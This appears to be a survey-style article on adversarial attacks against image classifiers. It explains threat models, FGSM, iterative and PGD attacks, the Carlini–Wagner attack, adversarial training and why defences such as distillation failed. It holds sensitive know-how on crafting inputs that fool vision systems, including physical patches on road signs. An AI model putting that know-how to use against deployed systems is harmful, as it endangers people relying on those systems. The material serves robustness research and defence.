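# The shift in adversarial attack research from single-step perturbations to iterative, physical, natural-looking and universal attacks

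## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are described

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while people still read it correctly. In the standard example, a driver recognizes an altered stop sign, but the car's image classifier labels it "speed limit". The procedure that produces such an input is an adversarial attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, traces such attacks back to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when two groups demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to see could make deep image networks err.

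Early attacks on image networks slightly altered the pixels of a digital file, often in a single computational step. Later attacks take many steps, still work after being printed and photographed, look like ordinary objects, or reuse one change on many images and models. Surveys tend to present this shift as progress towards real danger. For instance, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that physical attacks have "successfully bridged the gap" between digital weaknesses and real-world threats. Whether that is right depends on what each kind of attack assumes about the attacker.

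Researchers define "adversarial example" in different ways. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it was made by altering an existing one. Most of the literature uses the term only for an existing input that the model handled correctly until an attacker changed it, usually slightly. The term has this narrower meaning below.

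*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both security and worst-case testing as reasons to study such inputs. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it at once.

### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier is a function f that turns a list of numbers into a score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A colour image x of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. For a photo of a stop sign, the loss is close to zero when nearly all the score goes to "stop sign" and large when most of it goes to other classes. Training adjusts the model's internal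 numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

The gradient holds one number for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises, so it shows the attacker which way to adjust each value. Suppose the gradient for one red value is +0.2. Raising that value by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.002. If the gradient were −0.2, the attacker would lower the value instead. The final change the attacker adds to the input x is the perturbation, written δ, and the adversarial example is x + δ.

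The budget ε caps the size of δ. Under the most common measure, L∞ ("L-infinity"), ε is the most that any single value may change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each stored value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. If one pixel of the stop sign has the values (180, 30, 40), the attacker may change it to anything between (172, 22, 32) and (188, 38, 48). The attacker may change every other pixel within the same limit at the same time.

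The other common measure, L2, is the total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values by the full 8/255 covers an L2 distance of about 12.2. With an L2 budget of 12.2 and no L∞ limit, an attacker could instead switch about 50 pixels from black to white and leave the rest untouched, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

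Budgets also vary in size. In an example from Guo and colleagues with a budget of 4/255, the classifier labelled a clean photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence but gave the perturbed version a wrong label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger budget of 16/255, which is common in work on transfer between models.

All these limits are proxies for human perception, based on the assumption that a small numerical change does not alter an input's true class. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. However, a model that resists every change within 8/255 can still misclassify a sign with a sticker on it. In some fields, the size of the change hardly matters. An attacker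 can change a malicious program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage.

### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker with full white-box knowledge also knows the details of any defence in place. An attack designed to defeat a particular defence is an *adaptive attack*.

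In the *black-box* setting, the attacker lacks the model's weights but can query the model and learn from its outputs. This is harder when the system returns only the final label instead of a score for each class. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use transfer, which means computing the adversarial example on a surrogate model whose weights they have, then presenting it to the attacked model. The strict rules in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) forbid any queries to the attacked model while the attacker builds the example.

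For example, an engineer at a car maker has white-box access to the car's vision model. A car owner can send queries by holding signs up to the camera and watching the dashboard. Someone who tampers with a roadside sign to fool passing cars of unknown make has to rely on transfer.

Terms for the cases in between are less settled. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is in the *grey-box* setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a *no-box* level for attackers with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it, a situation Wang and colleagues would count as black-box.

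Most robustness research assumes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because owners guard the weights, and adds that owners can also limit the rate of queries. This objection does not apply where a developer builds on a model with public weights. Elsewhere it seems right about likely attackers, but white-box tests still measure the worst case. A successful white-box attack proves that a damaging input exists within the perturbation budget, but not that an outsider could find it.

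### What the attacker wants, and how researchers count success

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 80". Targeted attacks are harder. Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps of computation for untargeted attacks in their benchmark and 300 for targeted ones.

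The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that make the model err in the intended way. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while others count any change of label. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) counts every image whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

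An attack's success rate depends on how it is counted. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack. The attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80. It also changes the predicted labels of 10 of the 20 images the model already got wrong, 5 of them to the correct label. The success rate is 25% if it is the share of originally correct images that the model now gets wrong (20 of 80), 30% if it is the share of all images whose predicted label changed, and 35% if it is the share of all images that the model gets wrong after the attack.

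An attack's measured success can depend heavily on its goal. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) pasted small square patches onto photographs, each patch computed to produce one chosen label, such as "banana" or "cup". On models that had gone through adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples to resist them, the patches almost never produced the chosen label, yet accuracy fell about as much as it did on ordinary models. Measuring only targeted success, the rate at which the chosen label appears, would therefore make the trained models look safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, states as a general rule that success rates under different threat models or goals cannot be compared directly.

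### The general attack problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the basic attack as one optimisation problem: from a set S of allowed perturbations, choose the δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. With an L∞ budget, S contains every perturbation that changes no value by more than ε. A more general form covers the later kinds of attack as well:

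$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,f,\,t}\Big[\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol t stands for anything that alters the input between the attacker's change and the model, such as a printer shifting the colours, a car approaching at an angle, or dimmer sunlight. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over several inputs x, several models f, several transformations t, or any combination of these. The basic attack uses one input, one model, and a t that leaves the input unchanged. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and minimises the loss.

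Each property in the history of the field alters one part of this formula.

- **More steps** change only the method of solution. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and makes one move. An iterative attack computes it again after each small move and stays inside S throughout.
- **Transfer** calls for an average over models. The attacker looks for a δ that works on every surrogate at hand, in the hope that it also works on a model outside the group. (A single surrogate sometimes suffices.)
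- **Universality** calls for an average over inputs, so that one fixed δ serves many images.
- **Physical realisability** calls for an average over transformations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step under the name *expectation over transformation*, because ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working when the viewpoint or the light changed.
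- **Natural appearance** changes S, the list of what the attacker may do.

Choosing the best perturbation in S separately for each image always gives an average loss at least as high as using one perturbation from S for all of them. For example, suppose the attacker has two images and S contains only two perturbations. The first perturbation reaches a loss of 5 on image A and 1 on image B, and the second reaches 1 on image A and 4 on image B. Choosing separately for each image gives an average loss of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The best single choice is the first perturbation, which gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The same is true of averages over models or transformations.

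An attacker who wants to raise the loss again has to enlarge S, and experiments support this. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of viewpoints and distortions generally required a larger perturbation. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed printable patches meant to work in any scene, and these had to be much larger than a change that fools one known model on one image. A larger perturbation is not necessarily visible, though, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations that were nearly invisible.

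Pintor and colleagues used all three averages together. They computed each patch on 20 photographs and three networks, randomly rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels. They then tried the patches on 5,000 other photographs and 127 models. Success was highest on the three networks used to compute the patches. Averaging over a sample does not guarantee success outside it, so a transferable or universal attack needs testing on models or images that the attacker did not use.

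Their patches also show that S need not involve a small ε. The attacker may choose any colours inside a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, but may not change anything outside it. The patch replaces part of the image, so the addition in the formula becomes a paste operation.

Gilmer and colleagues sort the possible rules by what a human observer would tolerate. With a road sign they look roughly like this:

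| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Road-sign version |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A photograph of one particular stop sign with invisible pixel changes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that leaves its content clear | The same sign with stickers or odd colours, still plainly that sign |
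| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would accept as real | Any sign that drivers would take for genuine |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Any picture of any stop sign, however strange |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A board of coloured noise that the model labels "stop sign" |

A natural-looking attack has to meet something like the non-suspicious rule. People notice the change but take it for something ordinary, whereas they don't notice an imperceptible change.

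### Telling the properties apart on a stop sign

The stop sign is a useful example because it clearly shows that an attack can have some of these properties without others. It is not a likely target for crime, though, as Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

An attack can be universal without being physical. An attacker adds a fixed pattern, of the kind that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, to every frame from the car's camera, and the classifier errs on most frames, whether they show stop signs, trees or lorries. But the pattern covers the whole image and is added after the camera captures it, so the attacker needs access to the car's software. The computation also doesn't account for printing, distance or changing light.

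*Physical but not natural-looking.* The attacker prints a bright patch like the one Brown and colleagues made and glues it to the stop sign. Their patch came from an ordinary colour printer and made a classifier report "toaster" when placed next to a real banana on a table. Drivers would notice such a patch on a stop sign, but Brown and colleagues argue that people may take it for art and that many systems run with nobody checking the inputs. They also tried disguising the patch by requiring it to stay close to a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern. In the formula, this replaces S with a new set centred on the disguise.

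An attack can look natural without transferring to other classifiers. For example, an attacker may place a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and drivers take them for vandalism. If the attacker chose the positions using only one classifier, that classifier may return "speed limit" while a different classifier in another car still returns "stop".

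## Single-step attacks and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that changes every input value by the maximum amount allowed. Many later iterative attacks repeat smaller versions of this step.

### Deriving the step

FGSM treats the loss near the image as if it were a straight line. Write g for the gradient at the original image and gᵢ for its entry for input value i. For a small perturbation δ,

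$$L(f(x+\delta),y)\;\approx\; L(f(x),y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only needs to make the sum large. Under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, so the best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

If three input values have gradients of +0.2, −0.05 and +0.001, and ε is 0.01, FGSM changes them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The third value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 200 times smaller. An L∞ constraint limits each value separately, so moving the third doesn't restrict the others. Under an L2 constraint, the limit applies to the combined size of the changes, and the best single step is proportional to the gradient.

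A linear model shows how these small changes can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "stop sign" if this score is above zero. One image has a score of 0.6. With ε = 0.01, FGSM lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so together they reduce it by 1.0 to −0.4, and the model no longer outputs "stop sign". If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03.

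In general the shift is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. A linear model with more inputs is therefore easier to fool at the same ε, provided the weights do not shrink as n grows. The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear model, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range.

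### Are deep networks linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, rather than from extreme nonlinearity as researchers had suspected. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and small changes to the input then add up much as they do in the example above.

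"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presented the success of the simple fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as its main evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network of piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network of radial basis function units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%.

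*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linearity assumption behind FGSM on networks that divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how much the linear approximation weakens a single-step attack. On Inception v3, a large image network with ordinary training, a single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but it still made the network misclassify 69.6% of images. The network is clearly not linear across the whole perturbation budget, but because an attack can change so many pixels, a roughly correct direction is often enough to change the label.

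### Why one step was worth having

Before FGSM, Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a slower optimisation method that computes the gradient many times for each image. They had also trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but the attack took too much computation to run throughout training. Each training update changes the weights, and with them the perturbations that work best, so the attack has to run again on every batch of images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free* that an attack with N steps makes training about N times slower. FGSM roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

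Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore generate new adversarial examples throughout training. They minimised the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same attack as the training. With a larger network and longer adversarial training, the error rate on clean digits averaged 0.78%, against 0.94% for the earlier network without adversarial training. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM images.

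Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines and replaced half of the images in each batch with adversarial ones. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They preferred a variant of FGSM that takes its single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

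Against that attack at ε = 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points. But it gave almost no resistance when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times within the same perturbation limit. Accuracy was then 1.5% for the adversarially trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one.

### Label leaking

In these experiments, Kurakin and colleagues got implausibly high accuracy on attacked images when they both trained and tested a network with standard FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones, so the attack was making images easier for it to classify.

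They called this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of plus and minus signs carries information about that label. If the gradient for dog photographs nearly always has the same signs in one corner, FGSM puts the same faint pattern there in nearly every dog photograph, and the network can learn that this pattern means "dog". The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, whose output is less predictable, or a single-step attack that did not need the correct label. They advised against testing robustness with FGSM computed from the true label.

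The attack's use of the true label may not fully explain label leaking, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the attack did not use that label. At some perturbation budgets, a step along the gradient of a network trained this way lowered the loss instead of raising it.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues showed why single-step training can produce misleading gradients. Training lowers the network's loss on FGSM images. The network can reach a low loss by becoming robust to every perturbation in the budget, but also by making FGSM a weak attack. The second happens when the loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there points the wrong way, which is called *gradient masking*.

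For example, suppose the loss at the original image is 0.1. Raising one pixel value by 1/255 reduces the loss to 0.05, but raising it by 8/255 increases the loss to 3. Lowering it by 8/255 gives a loss of 0.2. The gradient at the original image is negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel value and reaches a loss of 0.2, although a loss of 3 is possible within the same budget. An attacker who first raises the value by 2/255 finds that the loss is now increasing and keeps raising the value.

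Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss of an iterative attack, compared with 19% on the ordinary network, and it fooled Kurakin's network on 26.6% of images. When they added a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same budget, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack that computed two gradients and used no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the image. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, also caused more errors (36.3%) than those computed on Kurakin's network itself.

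Their remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, adds to the training data adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. For Inception v3, the highest error rate caused by any transferred attack in their tests fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. The new networks remained about as vulnerable as before to white-box iterative attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

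Tramèr and colleagues also trained on examples from their random-step attack. On MNIST, the resulting network correctly classified more than 90% of those examples, but only 18.0% of examples from 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack built from small FGSM steps.

Wong and colleagues made the idea work with two changes, starting from a random point anywhere within the budget and then taking a full-size step. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. They tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack restarted from ten random points. They used the same general techniques to speed up all the training runs in the table.

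| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
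| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues originally published for seven-step PGD training, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was still more than four percentage points better. The robustness of the single-step networks was nonetheless real. On small MNIST networks, where robustness can be checked exactly, Wong and colleagues proved that 96.8% of test images were safe from every perturbation up to 0.1 after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

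The two zeros in the table are cases of *catastrophic overfitting*. Within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while the network still resists the attack used in training. Clean accuracy also stays high, so the collapse doesn't show up in either measurement. Wong and colleagues recommended running a short PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopping when accuracy under it drops.

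The cause of this collapse is still disputed. Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations lack variety, since FGSM from the original image only produces changes of exactly ε, −ε or 0. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, rejected this explanation. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. In their experiments, a random start no longer prevented the collapse at larger ε. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack already lowers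 the loss on a few training images, which may be an early sign.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting by saving the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by more than two thirds. A loss this flat does almost nothing to move the weights back. A three-step attack failed to reveal the problem, as accuracy under it rose to 86% on a network that ten-step PGD defeated.

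### Single-step methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still actively study single-step training because it takes less computation than multi-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network with more than twenty methods and tested each with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% accuracy under these attacks. The score stayed above zero because the benchmark keeps the most robust version of the network from each run. LIET, a single-step method that Pan and Yao helped develop, reached 49.99% after about 43 minutes of training. The best multi-step method reached 50.49% after about 117 minutes.

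Some of the low-compute methods are unreliable, though. One scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Pan's own method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in four runs, but Pan notes that this is still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

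FGSM is now mostly used as a baseline attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it fooled the network used to compute the perturbations on 49.2% of images, while its ten-step version did so on 99.6%, though FGSM transferred slightly better to other models. Some evaluations still rely on it more heavily. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that check the security of medical models, uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and also hardens some of the models by training them on FGSM examples. The benchmark includes other kinds of tests, but those hardened models' resistance to FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because a network with catastrophic overfitting would also resist it.

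## Iterative and optimisation-based attacks

Iterative attacks began with L-BFGS in 2013, before FGSM, and researchers returned to iterative methods from 2016. The newer attacks need the same access as white-box FGSM, so their threat model is no more realistic. They changed the evidence about defences, because many networks that withstood weak attacks failed against stronger ones.

### The L-BFGS attack

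Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong label t. An optimiser cannot easily work with the condition "the label must be t", because a label switches abruptly and has no slope to follow. They therefore minimised a sum of two terms, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+L(f(x+\delta),t)$$

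The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network's prediction moves towards label t. The constant c sets the trade-off between them. A large c leaves the image almost unchanged and the label correct, while a c close to zero changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for a series of values of c to find the closest adversarial example.

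The attack takes its name from L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the loss curves. Goodfellow and colleagues described the attack as reliable, and on some datasets people could not see the difference between the original and altered images. It is slow because it runs a full optimisation for every image and repeats it for each value of c.

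L-BFGS and FGSM also have different objectives. FGSM looks for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas the L-BFGS attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a fixed outcome. Later iterative attacks fall into the same two groups.

### Repeating the FGSM step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the *basic iterative method* in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It repeats FGSM with a small step α and clips the result after each step, so that no value ends up more than ε from the original:

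$$x^{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y)\big)\Big)$$

A toy model with two input values shows why it helps to recompute the gradient. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, measured as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The model's safety margin is

$$m = 0.5-u-0.2v+0.9uv$$

and the attack succeeds if m is negative. At the original input m is 0.5, and raising either u or v slightly lowers it. FGSM therefore raises both by the full amount and lands on (1, 1), where m is 0.2, so the attack fails. The slopes at the starting point contain no trace of the term 0.9uv, which adds 0.9 to the margin when both changes are at their maximum.

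An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25 discovers this term on the way:

| Move | u | v | m | What lowers m from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | raise u, raise v |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | raise u, lower v |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 | raise u, lower v |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.37 | raise u, lower v |

After the first move, the slope in v is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.25 = +0.025, so raising v further would now help the model. The attacker reverses direction in v and succeeds on the third move. If the attack continued, the fifth move would take u to 1.25, and clipping would bring it back to 1. The search would end at (1, −1), where m is −1.2, its lowest value in the budget.

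Against an ordinary network, iteration helps more when the attacker wants a particular wrong label than when any error will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared FGSM with the iterative method on Inception v3, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. When any wrong label counted as success, both methods succeeded on every image, with the same average change of 0.004, or about 1/255. When the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen label, FGSM succeeded on only 2% of images, however large the step, while the iterative method succeeded on 99%, with an average change of 0.01.

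### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues developed the most widely used version, *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Projection moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ budget, this is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method. With an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks any perturbation that is too long to the permitted length. For example, if the budget is 1 and a step leads to δ = (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5, projection gives (0.8, 0.6).

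PGD also starts from a random point within the budget. A network's loss can have many peaks, and an attacker who always starts at the original image climbs only one of them. Testers often run PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search would find much higher peaks in the loss by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The peaks lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture covers only gradient-based attacks, so it gives no assurance of robustness where the gradients are misleading.

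They then used PGD for adversarial training, which they wrote as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner problem is the basic attack, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of images, and the outer problem is to find the weights that keep the resulting loss low. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation is the correct one for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, because their loss is not smooth and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

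The network also had to be large. A small network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD on MNIST learned to give every image the same label, although it could learn the ordinary task. For CIFAR-10 they made the network's layers ten times wider and trained it with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under attack, its measured robustness depended on the attack:

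| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under one 40-step attack run and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Accuracy fell sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the one used in training.

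### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the question behind L-BFGS, the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\cdot h(x+\delta),\qquad h(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the *logits*, the network's raw class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Suppose "stop sign" has a logit of 9 and the target "speed limit" has 4. Then h is 5, and the optimiser reduces h by closing this gap. Once "speed limit" leads, h stays at zero (with κ = 0), and the optimiser only has to shrink the change to the input. A larger κ requires the target to lead by a wider margin, so the network gives the wrong answer with more confidence.

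In this formula c multiplies the term for the wrong label, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplies the size of the change, so a larger c produces a larger perturbation that succeeds more often. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, though the changes were then larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w. They also rounded the result to whole pixel values, a step that earlier work had mostly ignored.

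The choice of h matters because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is almost flat near an image that the network classifies with confidence. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large at the end, when the size of the change has almost no effect on the optimisation. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c works throughout. In one comparison on MNIST, the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit version.

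The attack reached the chosen label on every image in every dataset tested. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change for a randomly chosen label was 0.33. On ImageNet, an L∞ version could produce any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. These attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ methods, but none took longer than a few minutes per image.

### Why defensive distillation failed

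Carlini and Wagner built their attack partly to test *defensive distillation*, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network and uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size. During both rounds of training, softmax divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, and a value of 100 worked best. The defender then deploys the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

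The second network compensates for the division by making its logits about 100 times larger. Without the division, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1 and every other class almost exactly 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS then has no gradient to follow and stops, although adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again with the logit-based objective.

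Their own attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. Distillation raised the attack's average L2 change for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing these defences argued that they worked against white-box attackers, but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences had the same failure, relying on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence itself. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that each defence's designers had chosen.

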